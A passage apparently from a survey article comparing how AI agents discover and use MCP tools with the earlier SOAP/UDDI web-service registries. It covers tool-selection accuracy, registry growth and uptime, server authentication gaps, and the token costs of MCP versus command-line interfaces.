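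*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) builds its test from several ways that similar tools can mislead a model. Its 100 invented tools include `create_event`, offered when the task requires changing an existing event; `update_event`, offered before the model knows which event to change; and the nearly identical `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. Each tool works and would be right in some other situation, so a schema checker would not flag the wrong choice.

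Hosts with many tools usually run a search first and show the model a shortlist, which also saves space in the context window. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) tested how long the shortlist should be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when every list had five tools, and 93.1% of the time when the search system shortened the lists when it could. The gap was wider on queries where the search had found the right tool but hadn't ranked it first, at 60.9% against 76.8%.

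When a collection is large, a shortlist can also omit the right tool. In a collection of 3,251 tools, a list of five contained the right tool for only 64.7% of queries. For the rest, no language model could have chosen correctly from the list. Lists of flexible length did slightly worse overall (61.9%), but they included the right tool in 16.7% of the difficult cases, where the search had ranked it between sixth and twentieth. The fixed list included it in none of those cases.

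Descriptions of MCP tools share some of WSDL's faults. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) finds at least one kind of flaw in most MCP servers, and repeated tool names alone affect about 73% of them. Its experiments indicate that the quality of a description directly affects how likely a model is to select the tool. The comparison with the 391 WSDL files is imperfect because the two studies count different faults. Still, providers seem about as careless as they were in 2010, and a bad description now has a more immediate effect, because the agent picks another tool or uses this one wrongly.

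Benchmarks probably understate the problem. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* notes that most published servers don't run as they are, so researchers tend to test popular servers or those they could get working. MCPZoo, the largest effort to avoid this bias, collected 64,611 servers and had AI agents repair them, but only 37,288 (58%) could then be tested.

### Ten steps at 95%

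A model is more likely to fail at a task that takes ten calls than at one that takes a single call. Suppose it gets each call right 95% of the time, the calls are independent, and it never corrects a mistake. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per call, it would be about 90%.

The shortest correct solution to an MCP-Atlas task averages 9.8 tool calls, according to Bandi and colleagues. If every call had to succeed, Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate of 69.8% would imply a success rate of 96.4% per call, and Claude Opus 5's 85.8% would imply 98.4%. The failure rate per call would have fallen by more than half, from 3.6% to 1.6%. According to Scale AI's web page, a typical task takes three to six calls. With five, the success rates per call would be 93.1% and 97.0%. These estimates are rough, because an answer can pass with some facts missing and because models do correct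 themselves.

Error recovery changes the arithmetic a lot. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds and *d* the share of failed steps that the agent notices. If it retries once, with the same chance of success as before, the chance of getting through the step is

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

With *p* at 95%, the results for ten steps are:

| Failures the agent notices | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
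|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% |
| Nine in ten | 99.3% | 93% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% |

An agent that notices its mistakes therefore does far better than the plain 60% suggests, even though it makes no fewer of them. Scale AI's rule change in April 2026 gives some idea of the size of this effect in practice. The company added retries for temporary tool errors, replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls, and changed the grader. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3% to 69.8% with no change to the model. Because all three changes came at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the retries.

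The formula assumes that a retry is independent of the first attempt, but if a tool's description is wrong, the model will probably make the same mistake again. Recovery also depends on *d*, which Kraishan found is much lower for plausible wrong values than for explicit errors. In the advertising task, an agent that found the three tied campaigns and reported only one of them would have received no error. Retries can also charge a card twice, as in Li's experiments. MCP-Atlas grades only the final answer, so a model could pass after repeating an action along the way.

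Bandi and colleagues attributed 10.3% of the failures they diagnosed to failed recovery. The models had to recover from many problems on real servers, such as limits on how often a client may call and results spread over several pages.

### A choice that is hard to inspect

The 2002 matchmaker could show why it recommended a car dealer to someone who wanted a sedan. Sedan was directly below car in its ontology, so the match was exact. Given the same ontology and advertisements, it would give the same answer every time. A host can log which tool a language model called and with what inputs, but the log doesn't record why the model chose that tool over a similar one. If the user asks, the model will give a reason, but it may not be the one that led to the choice.

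Polleres and colleagues add that when a model reconciles two tools' formats, there is no contract between the tools to check and no rule to repair when calls fail or repeat. The model's behaviour may also vary between runs. In their study of tool-calling tests, Bhat and colleagues found scores up to 18.9 points apart when they reran the same set-up.

But the old systems were transparent only about what people had put into them. The matchmaker would have produced a logically flawless explanation for sending the car buyer to the insurer's valuation service. A model's work can also be partly examined. Bandi and colleagues' automatic diagnosis could assign causes to failures from the recorded steps, although such a diagnosis is itself a language model's judgment.

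The objection matters more for some tasks than for others. Few people will want proof that the agent chose the best of three sources for Disney's share price, as long as the price is right. But a bank that has to justify which of three payment services received a customer's money can't rely on the model's own account of its choice. The bank can remove the choice by connecting only one payment service, as many hosts already do, but then the agent isn't finding services for itself. Polleres and colleagues see room for descriptions that are partly formal and partly in ordinary language. A payment tool's provider might state the currency and the effect on the account in a form that software can check, and describe the rest in English.

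## Registries, trust and the wish to be found

A bank that connects its agent to one payment service has already chosen the service and decided to trust it with the money. If an agent looks for services by itself, someone else has to settle where it can find them and which ones it can trust. SOAP's planners expected a public registry, built on the UDDI standard, to help with finding services, but they made little provision for trust. The registry closed after about five years.

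### A phone book for web services

Ariba, which sold purchasing software, proposed UDDI with IBM and Microsoft in August 2000, according to *Diff for Milestones* (2006), a page from the standard's website. According to a 2002 ITBusiness.ca column, some people had called the public registry a phone book for web services, and others a Yahoo! for businesses.

According to *A Survey of Public Web Services* (Kim and Rosu, 2003), several companies each ran a copy of the registry, and an entry published in one copy reached the others within 24 hours. Anyone could read the entries for free. However, the search looked only at names, not descriptions, so a brokerage that typed "share price" would not have found a service called StockQuote.

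UDDI's founders handed the specification to the standards consortium OASIS in July 2002. OASIS approved version 2 in May 2003 and version 3 in February 2005. That December, the operators announced that they would close the public registry on 12 January 2006.

IBM, Microsoft and SAP presented the closure of the UDDI Business Registry as the end of a successful test. In OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, they wrote that the registry's main purpose had been to prove that the specification worked across different companies' software. They said this goal "was met and far exceeded" and that the registry had managed more than 50,000 entries.

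In *UDDI R.I.P* (March 2010), Tilkov called this spin. He said the directory had only ever held "hello world examples" and other leftovers from people trying it out, and that the operators had closed it when its failure became too obvious to ignore. He thought UDDI was dead inside companies too. Its specification ran to 420 pages, and anyone who used it for something useful had to customise it in ways that other companies' software didn't support.

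*Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry*, a post on Microsoft's developer blogs, acknowledges that the copies of the registry had worked together but calls the closure a "tragedy of the commons type of story". Anyone could publish an entry, but because the registry had no direct funding, nobody checked entries or removed old ones, and much of the data was poor.

The operators probably described the technical result correctly. But in 2002 ITBusiness.ca still understood the registry as a place where managers would look for suppliers when starting a project. If the operators only ever meant it as a demonstration, the trade press didn't know that.

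### What the public registry contained

Kim and Rosu downloaded the registry's entries every week from August 2003. About 1,000 of them referred to a web service, so most of the operators' 50,000 entries must have been records of other kinds. Roughly 67% of the 1,000 had no retrievable WSDL file, and many of the files retrieved had syntax errors or lacked mandatory parts. On 7 November 2003 they had 294 valid files. About 16% of the services with valid entries were down at any given time, which leaves roughly 250 working services, a quarter of those registered.

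Some of these were not really businesses. When one server became unavailable in October, 54 services disappeared, all of them on a Microsoft site for winners of a programming award. The biggest host was a site of Visual Basic examples. By the end of January 2004, Kim and Rosu counted about 1,200 registered services, slightly more than in August, but slightly fewer of them were valid.

People who wanted a web service had better places to look than the registry. *Web Service Discovery* (Bachlechner, Lausen and colleagues, 2006) compared the registry with eight specialised portals and with ordinary search engines, and found that Google had by far the most WSDL files. Google wasn't well suited to the job either, because it couldn't restrict a search to working services and it ranked pages partly by the links between them, a method that doesn't apply to WSDL files.

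Hwang (2010), in *A Survey on Public Web Service Repositories*, collected 1,789 entries from five independent directories rather than from UDDI. Hwang then discarded invalid entries and removed duplicates, a method close to that of a 2005 survey by Fan and Kambhampati, which left 674 entries (38%). Nearly a third of these offered a single operation, and 64% had a description of fewer than 20 words. Hwang also looked for services that a program could chain together, and found no chain of more than three operations.

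Hwang's article describes IBM's public registry as still open four years after it closed, so its data may be older than the article and can't establish how many public services existed in 2010. Still, after years of vendor support, both surveys found a few hundred usable services, while the companies behind UDDI had planned for a worldwide market.

### Contracts and unpaid checking

The Microsoft author blamed the supply of listings, which were bad because nobody paid for checks. An ITBusiness.ca columnist, writing while the registry was still young, pointed instead to demand. The columnist found it hard to imagine a manager searching the registry and "calling names at random". Most organisations already issued requests for proposals and let suppliers come to them.

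A brokerage that needs stock quotes has to agree with a supplier on the price, how fast the data must arrive, the right to show the data to its own customers, and who pays if a wrong quote causes a loss. This takes weeks of negotiation, during which the supplier can email the address of its WSDL file, so a registry would have saved the brokerage a few minutes. Steve Loughran, one of Tilkov's readers, made the same point more sharply. He wrote that the idea of a broker between companies had never made sense to anyone except the people who wanted to be the brokers, and that a company couldn't switch suppliers that dynamically anyway.

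Poor checking was not the registry's only problem, since no checked directory took its place. The Microsoft author had guessed that one would, with third parties charging a fee and guaranteeing the quality of their listings. Bachlechner and colleagues also expected central portals to become more important for a while, and named Amazon and a company called StrikeIron as profitable examples. But neither was really a directory, and programmers used Amazon's services because they already knew Amazon.

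Registries were used more inside companies. In November 2004 the insurer The Hartford and the broker Charles Schwab described UDDI registries as core parts of their own systems. An employee searching such a registry doesn't need to ask whether a service's owner is honest. The contract explanation fits this pattern better than the lack of checks on listings does. Bad listings made the public registry unpleasant to use, but good ones would probably not have brought many buyers.

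Agents might change the demand side, because some of their requests are too small to justify a contract. Nobody would negotiate a contract for one currency conversion or the opening hours of a museum in another country, and a programmer in 2004 wouldn't have written a client for either. It is unclear how many valuable requests are of this kind.

### The MCP Registry

MCP's maintainers opened an official registry, the MCP Registry, as a preview on 8 September 2025, with no guarantee that its data would last (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still labels it a preview and names Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among its backers. Like UDDI, the registry holds descriptions and addresses of services, not the services themselves. heise's *MCP Registry launched* explains that other directories can copy from it and that companies can build private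 registries on the same design.

A publisher who wants a name tied to a web domain must prove control of that domain, for instance through its DNS records, the settings used to find the domain's machines on the internet. An agent's owner can therefore be fairly sure who published a listing under the quote company's own domain, though the proof doesn't establish that the quotes are right or that the company pays its debts. Anyone can also report an entry that contains spam or malicious code or impersonates another service, and the maintainers can then remove it.

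Unlike the UDDI registry, this one has grown very fast:

| Date in 2026 | Size of the official registry | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 3,510 active servers | Bharti |
| 28 July | 18,966 active servers | Bharti |
| 22 August | 24,135 servers | *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* |
| 24 October | 49,562 records | Wang and colleagues |
| 5 December | 78,140 listings | AgentMarketIndex |

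Slight differences in how the counts define a server can't explain a twentyfold rise in about seven months. Other directories hold even more. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) merged several of them, removed duplicates, and found 124,267 projects with accessible code. The Chinese search company Baidu's directory alone had 44,611 valid entries, and Tencent's had 971. An earlier study cited in *From REST to MCP* (2025) found only 8,401 valid projects among 17,630 entries in six registries.

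Many of these projects are experiments. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) mentions a survey of 1,899 open-source servers in which only 583 passed a "non-toy" filter requiring ten stars (bookmarks from other programmers) on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Nobody can read 78,140 listings by hand, but keeping up with changes may take less work than that number suggests. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the registry through 120 snapshots over 88.6 days. Entries for three quarters of the servers with enough history never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. In the last 30 days, publishers changed about 39 descriptions a day.

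Bharti tested rechecking only the servers that change most often, with a budget of 5% of the registry. This caught only about 20% of the description changes among servers already on record, because few of them had any earlier change to rank them by. About half of all description changes came from new servers with no history. Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of each description, rechecking an entry whenever its fingerprint changes, and sweeping the whole registry at intervals.

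Software can now do some of the reading that the UDDI operators would have had to pay people to do. Bharti already runs a language model over the registry's descriptions and publishes the model's verdicts as advice. But the registry caps these descriptions at 100 characters, and they are separate from the tool definitions that an agent reads. A server's operator can change every tool without changing the description, and a check of the registry would miss this.

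### How many MCP servers answer

In August 2026, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* tested 400 servers drawn at random from those that users install on their own computers through npm, the main package directory for JavaScript. Of these, 195 started and completed the opening handshake, 150 never started, 53 needed credentials, and two had no package to install. Each server got one attempt, so some of the failures may have been temporary. A hand-picked set of 24 better-known servers did better, with 16 starting.

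Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew 1,000 servers that run on the internet and contacted each of them on 24 October and again on 24 November. Set beside the UDDI figures, the results look like this:

| Sample | Entries | Working or asking for a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDDI registry, November 2003 | about 1,000 | about 250 | 25% |
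| MCP Registry, installed locally, August 2026 | 400 | 248 | 62% |
| MCP Registry, remote, October 2026 | 1,000 | 918 | 92% |
| The same remote servers, November 2026 | 1,000 | 824 | 82% |

The MCP Registry is in much better condition than UDDI's was, but it is much younger, and its remote servers deteriorated noticeably within a month. The number that Wang and colleagues could not reach at all rose from 40 to 119. Many entries share a host, so a single failure may account for part of this rise, as it did for the 54 services in 2003. Liu and colleagues, who tested remote servers weekly, also found that the share of working servers fell.

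The descriptions also have fewer technical errors. Kim and Rosu found syntax errors in many WSDL files, whereas none of the 2,766 tools in the random draw had an invalid schema. The official MCP libraries generate schemas from code, which probably explains most of the difference. The optional annotations that mark a tool as read-only or destructive were missing from 58.8% of tools. Programmers have to add these by hand, and each server in the sample had them either on all of its tools or on none.

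The protocol versions in use show how slowly servers are maintained. Almost four months after the July 2026 revision, 73% of the remote servers whose version Wang and colleagues could observe answered only in the old style. Of the 27 servers that added the new version between October and November, 16 belonged to one domain. Wang and colleagues advise host makers to keep supporting the old handshake if they want to reach most servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) had already described a long tail of outdated projects that were unlikely to receive timely security fixes.

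### Logins and security checks

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet itself instead of a registry. They used search engines that index connected machines, and found 7,973 live MCP servers:

| Login | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, in which a user approves access and the host gets a limited pass | 2,428 | 30.45% |
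| A fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Not every server needs a login, since a service that gives out museum opening hours has nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported it to the company. They also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each server's login process.

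*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and found authentication deficiencies in 380 of them, a category that seems to cover more than a missing login. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* quotes the audit's finding that 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between two scans. Servers found by scanning probably include many that programmers ran only briefly, so they are likely to disappear faster than registered servers.

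Flaws in the tools themselves are also common. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned copies of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and reported 27,123 findings. It checked 150 of these by hand and confirmed 124 (83%) in a sandbox. That rate is unusually high. Another large study, summarised in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that fewer than half of the alerts it sampled from existing scanners were real. A directory that rejected every server with an alert would turn away many sound ones.

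Several defences are in use or under test. *MCPGuard* (2025) surveys scanners that examine a server before anyone connects to it, and a proposal to check a server's identity against a registry so that an impostor can't pass as a known service. The confirmed findings in *Agent Smith in Action* were reported to the maintainers and to the directories that listed the servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which collected 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 servers, proposes putting security guidance into the descriptions that models read. This could reduce careless calls, but it relies on the server's author to write the guidance, which a dishonest author won't do.

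Logins also make it harder for scanners to inspect servers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers from the official registry and from Smithery, a company that hosts and lists MCP servers. Only 76 accepted a connection. Of the 56 on Smithery's platform, 53 required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 elsewhere, so whether a server requires a login seems to depend more on its host than on its operator. Sohail's scanner could examine only seven servers, all of which passed.

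An independent inspector would therefore need an account with each service, which only the service's operator can grant. Few operators have a reason to grant one to a stranger who might publish bad news, unless the inspector controls access to millions of users.

### Directories with a gatekeeper

The directories that AI companies run for their own products work this way. Claude's directory lists over 950 servers, a little more than 1% as many as the official registry. Docker, which makes software for packaging programs so they run the same way on any machine, also keeps a directory, as does the coding assistant Cline. Unlike the UDDI operators, these companies have a business that suffers when the listings are bad. A Claude user who connects a broken or deceptive server, for example, will probably blame Anthropic.

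A curated directory can't be the universal layer UDDI's founders intended, because its owner decides who gets in. OpenAI's plugin store, now closed, shows the risk for providers, since companies whose plugins reached ChatGPT's users had no right to keep reaching them. An MCP server is easier to offer elsewhere because several hosts can connect to it, but its operator still has to apply to each directory.

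Use is even more concentrated than the listings. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* found download counts for 24,806 of the 78,140 servers in the official registry. These had about 99 million downloads in 30 days, 65% of them from ten servers. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, and the count leaves out most remote servers, so the exact share means little. But the pattern resembles the one around Amazon in 2004. Most demand goes to a few services that people already know, and a long public list does little to change that.

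### Cards at a known address

A website can be found without a registry because its owner puts pages at a public address and search engines collect them. MCP's maintainers want something similar for servers. A server card is a small file that describes a company's MCP server and sits at a predictable address on the company's website. A program that knows only the company's domain could fetch the card and learn where the server is and what it offers before connecting.

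The card isn't finished. Its working group's charter, published by Model Context Protocol, covers both the contents of the file and how programs find it. In August 2026, Soria Parra and Delimarsky reported that the group was still working on the address conventions.

Others have proposed their own conventions in the meantime. In an internet draft from March, *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, Serra (2026) noted that agents had no standard way to discover which domains run an MCP server. The draft would put the discovery file at `/.well-known/mcp-server` and allow a shorter notice in the domain's DNS records. Soden and Walker (2026), in *well-known MCP Commerce Profile*, add details for shops to a different file, `/.well-known/mcp.json`, which comes from a proposal that MCP's maintainers were then reviewing. A program that followed one draft would look in the wrong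 place for the other's file.

Hardly any website had a server card by the spring. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* describes a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains that found server cards or API catalogues (lists of a site's APIs in a standard format) on fewer than 15. Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large part of the web, rightly says that adoption is at an early stage. A company has little reason to publish a card before anyone has settled the format or written programs that look for it. OWL-S descriptions faced the same standstill in 2004.

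*ARD Specification* describes a discovery protocol from people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, in which an agent's software can send a request to a search service and get back suitable tools, MCP servers or other agents. The protocol includes a way to verify that an entry's publisher controls the name on it, and it lets several search services work together. A search service could use a language model to match a request for "share price" with an entry called StockQuote, which UDDI's name search couldn't do. Someone would still have to decide which of twenty quote services to put first, and would then be the broker that Loughran thought nobody wanted.

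### Opening, closing and charging

The use of a universal layer depends partly on whether companies want calls from strangers' agents. Sinofsky's example of Workday and Dash's experience with the social networks both suggest that a company with valuable data often doesn't. The remote servers in the official registry are more mixed. Wang and colleagues contacted 1,000 of them in October, and 626 answered openly while 292 asked for a login. An operator who registers a server but requires a login wants people to find it, but wants to deal only with customers who have an account. A stranger's agent can read the registry entry but can't use the server until a person signs up.

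Most website owners have not taken a position on AI's use of their content. In Cloudflare's scan, 78% of sites had a `robots.txt` file, which lists the pages automated visitors may read, but the great majority of these files were written for search engines. Only 4% stated any preference about the use of their content by AI, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026). The scan can't show how many sites block agents, because a site can do so without announcing it.

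Some site owners want agents to visit. Cloudflare's *From ranking to recommended* reports that site owners kept asking whether agents could use their sites and whether AI systems were recommending them. Cloudflare sells a tool that answers both questions, so it has an interest in describing the demand as strong. But a shop plausibly does want agents to visit, since it earns money whether a person or an agent places the order. A news site funded by advertising has the opposite incentive, because an agent that reads an article for its user doesn't look at the ads.

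Charging the agent is a way around this. Cloudflare's tool also checks for three standards for agents that buy things: x402, the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, though none of them counted towards a site's score in April 2026. Under x402, a server answers a request with a price, and the agent's software pays and repeats the request. Suppose the quote company charges one cent per share price. The caller needs no contract or account, and the company earns money from every unknown agent that pays, so it has a reason to be listed that Workday lacks. The risk moves to the caller, who pays before knowing whether the price given for Disney's shares is correct.

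Services that charge strangers have appeared quickly. On 5 December 2026 AgentMarketIndex listed 136,559 x402 entries, more than the 78,140 in its MCP list. The site's totals imply that only about 127 entries were on both lists, so most of the services that charge strangers aren't in the official MCP Registry. AgentMarketIndex had no payment receipt for any service in its catalogue, so its figures show that many sellers have set prices but not how many agents have paid them.

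## What a common layer costs, compared with writing code

An agent can pay for a share price over x402 with ordinary web requests and no MCP server. Programmers who think capable models don't need a tool protocol would have agents reach most services this way, by calling an API or running a command. Much of their case against MCP is that a model normally has to use tokens reading the tools' definitions before it can use any of them.

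### Counting the tokens

A language model remembers nothing between requests, so on every turn the host sends it the conversation so far, the results of earlier calls and the tool definitions. The number of tokens the model reads is roughly:

```
turns × (number of tools × tokens per definition) + results
```

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives the sizes for five common servers:

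| Server | Tools | Tokens for all definitions | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All five | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

If a task takes 20 turns with all five servers connected, the model reads 20 × 55,000 = 1.1 million tokens of definitions, even if it never calls a tool. *MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives a basic input price of $5 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, so the definitions would cost $5.50.

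Caching removes most of this cost. With Opus 4.8, storing the start of a prompt costs $6.25 per million tokens and reusing it costs $0.50 per million. The definitions then cost 34 cents on the first turn and about 3 cents on each of the other 19, or 87 cents in total. But cached definitions take up as much of the context window as uncached ones. The definitions from these five servers fill more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window before the user has typed anything, and Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens.

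Results add up in the same way. A 4,000-token reply that arrives on turn 5 of 20 is part of the next 15 requests, which adds 60,000 tokens. Moving data between tools uses even more tokens. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent asked to attach the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting to a customer's record. The model reads the transcript from Google Drive and then has to write it all out again as input to the next call, which can add 50,000 tokens and introduce copying errors.

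Server operators control part of this token use. GitHub's MCP server had 93 tools and took up 55,000 tokens in August 2025, but 23,000 tokens that October, according to posts from those months collected on Willison's blog (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which is MCP's home, acknowledges that a host connected to many servers can use more tokens explaining schemas than solving the problem.

### Loading only the tools a task needs

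With tool search, the host holds back most of the definitions. In Anthropic's version, it works like this:

1. The developer marks most tools as deferred. The model starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens and perhaps a few tools it uses all the time.
2. For a task that involves a code change, the model searches for "github".
3. The search returns the closest matches, and their full definitions enter the context window. Usually this means three to five tools and about 3,000 tokens.
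4. The model calls one of them as usual.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, searching for tools cuts the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large collections of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Because the search adds a step, Anthropic sees less benefit with fewer than ten tools. A search can also miss the right tool, as happened in the tests with 3,251 tools.

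Other hosts do something similar. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that can ask for tool names only, names with short descriptions, or full schemas. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts that used GitHub's server, which by then had 44 tools. One host, Hermes, sent seven tool descriptions with each request, including one tool for looking up the others and one for calling them by name. Its median completed run used 70,836 tokens, compared with 216,986 for four hosts that sent all 44. Hermes may differ from those hosts in other ways, so the search may not account for the whole threefold gap.

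### Letting the model write the calls

The host can also present MCP tools to the model as functions in a programming language. Suppose a user owns shares in 200 companies and asks what they are worth. With ordinary tool calls, the model asks for 200 prices, reads 200 replies and adds them up. With code, it writes something like this:

```
total = 0
for symbol, shares in holdings:
    total += shares * GetLastTradePrice(symbol)["price"]
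print(total)
```

The host runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited outside access. The script's calls still go to the MCP server, but only the total comes back to the model. In the sales example, the transcript would go from Google Drive to the customer's record without the model reading it, so private data would also stay out of the conversation.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives a worked example in which token use falls by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. In the company's internal measurements on complex research tasks, average use fell by only 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. The saving depends on how much of the data the model does not need to see. A script helps a lot with 200 share prices, but not with one, or with a document that the model has to read and think about.

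Code execution requires a sandbox, which someone has to build and monitor. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ten MCP servers and found that it significantly reduced token use and delay but gave attackers many more ways in.

### Command lines and skills

An agent that works from the command line needs only a shell, a few file operations and perhaps a line listing the installed programs. To open a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, it writes `gh pr create` with a title and a description. If it doesn't know a command, it runs the command with `--help` and reads the output, which uses tokens only when the agent looks it up.

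If a service has no command-line program, the agent can call its HTTP API from the shell, with or without documentation. Jeremy Daer, quoted by Willison, says raw API calls require a strong, expensive model because the agent has to handle paging, rate limits and failed logins itself. With a good command-line program, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 also succeed reliably.

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task calls for it. Anthropic released the format in October 2025 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation a year later. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026), agents wrote their own skills as they worked through a long series of tasks on business software. On ServiceNow, a system for running IT departments, this cut the average cost of a task from $0.78 to $0.44. The agents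 mostly wrote down pitfalls. In ERPNext, a business management program, one noted that setting a field called `so_required` to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. A schema would not have caught this, just as a programmer could not learn what a status field meant from a WSDL file.

These methods differ in what they do to MCP:

| Method | What the model reads | Effect on MCP |
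|---|---|---|
| Tool search | A search tool, then a few definitions | Sits on top of it |
| Code that calls tools | The definitions it needs, then the script's output | Sits on top of it |
| Command line or plain HTTP | Help text or documentation, if it needs any | Replaces it |
| Skills | Instructions for the task at hand | Either, since a skill can point to a command or to an MCP tool |

Two of the four methods are therefore improvements to MCP hosts, and their savings are no argument for dropping the protocol.

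### Why the comparisons disagree

StackOne's *MCP vs CLI for AI agents* reports a much-cited benchmark by the company Scalekit, in which MCP used 4 to 32 times as many tokens as the `gh` command for the same GitHub operations and failed 28% of the time. StackOne, which sells integrations, recommends command lines for developers' local tools but thinks the benchmark has little relevance to the online software that companies buy.

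Alier Forment and colleagues compared how many tokens agents use with MCP and with the command line. They had argued earlier that agents built for one job should drop general-purpose tooling, so they expected MCP to use more. Each agent had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository afterwards rather than rely on the agents' reports. In 13 cases, the same model in the same host completed the job both ways. The MCP run used 0.43 to 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Three of 19 runs failed with each method, though the failed MCP runs cost more.

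The choice of host mattered more than the choice of interface. Two minimal hosts that can't use MCP, pi and Tau, completed all eight of their runs with around 15,000 tokens each, which supports the view that GitHub work doesn't need MCP. Claude Code, also without any MCP server, used about 411,000 tokens, though that figure comes from two runs. It loads 27 tools of its own before starting the task. A small 27-billion-parameter model completed the task with 17,416 tokens in Tau and 2,418,828 in Codex with MCP, 139 times as many.

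Hou and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind MCP-Atlas, controlled for another difference by generating a command for each MCP tool, so both interfaces offered the same operations. Their 50 tasks imitated office work in two invented companies and usually took 50 to 100 tool calls.

| Model and interface | Turns per run | Tokens per run (mean) | Time (median) | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
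|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, MCP | 16.0 | 2.23 million | 423 s | $2.84 | $18.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, command line | 42.2 | 3.85 million | 597 s | $3.52 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5, MCP | 22.0 | 3.46 million | 223 s | $3.51 | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5, command line | 45.2 | 2.40 million | 267 s | $2.11 | $12.80 |

Dividing the cost of a run by the cost of a solved task gives success rates of 14% to 16% in all four rows, so the interface made little difference to how often these models succeeded. It did affect cost, but in opposite directions for the two models. Hou and colleagues think this is because Opus ran in Claude Code, which saves large MCP results to files, whereas GPT-5.5 ran in a simpler host that sent them again on every turn. The command line was slower with both models, partly because the agents had to discover the commands. Ranger, which sells software testing, likewise found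 in *The Hidden Cost of Fewer Tokens* that a browser-control tool used more tokens through MCP but finished sooner.

Older models were more sensitive to the interface. On tasks that required searching through a lot of data, Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 17.7% with the command line and 8.5% with MCP. On lighter tasks MCP did better, at 11.8% against 7.3%. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) also compared agents given the same operations in both forms. It tested six models, mostly small, in a simulated household, an online shop and a science laboratory. The command line scored higher in ten of the 18 pairings of model and environment, and MCP in the other eight.

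When the operations aren't identical, the gap can be large. Bechard and colleagues, who work for ServiceNow, ran 729 tasks on the company's own IT system, ERPNext and the code-hosting platform GitLab. Four models solved between 33% and 39% of the tasks with off-the-shelf MCP servers, and between 73% and 79% with a terminal and direct API calls. In one task, the MCP agent found the iPad the user wanted but had no tool for placing the order, so it opened a support ticket and failed. The terminal agent tried several wrong API addresses before it found the right one and ordered the iPad.

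Bechard and colleagues trace most of that gap to narrow tools. ServiceNow's MCP server had 83 tools, and agents using it solved less than a fifth of the tasks. ERPNext's server had seven more general tools, and agents using it did far better. An agent given a single tool that could send any API request closed nearly the whole gap. Bechard and colleagues attribute the problem to these particular servers, not to MCP.

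The opposite result comes from Mao and Pradhan (2026), in *MCP vs CLI Is the Wrong Fight*. Their company, Smithery, hosts MCP servers. In 756 runs, mostly with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, they tested how well agents could use three APIs with different amounts of help:

| What the agent had | Success | Median tokens when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Web address, no documentation | 53.0% | 69,736 |
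| Web address and API description | 75.8% | 92,716 |
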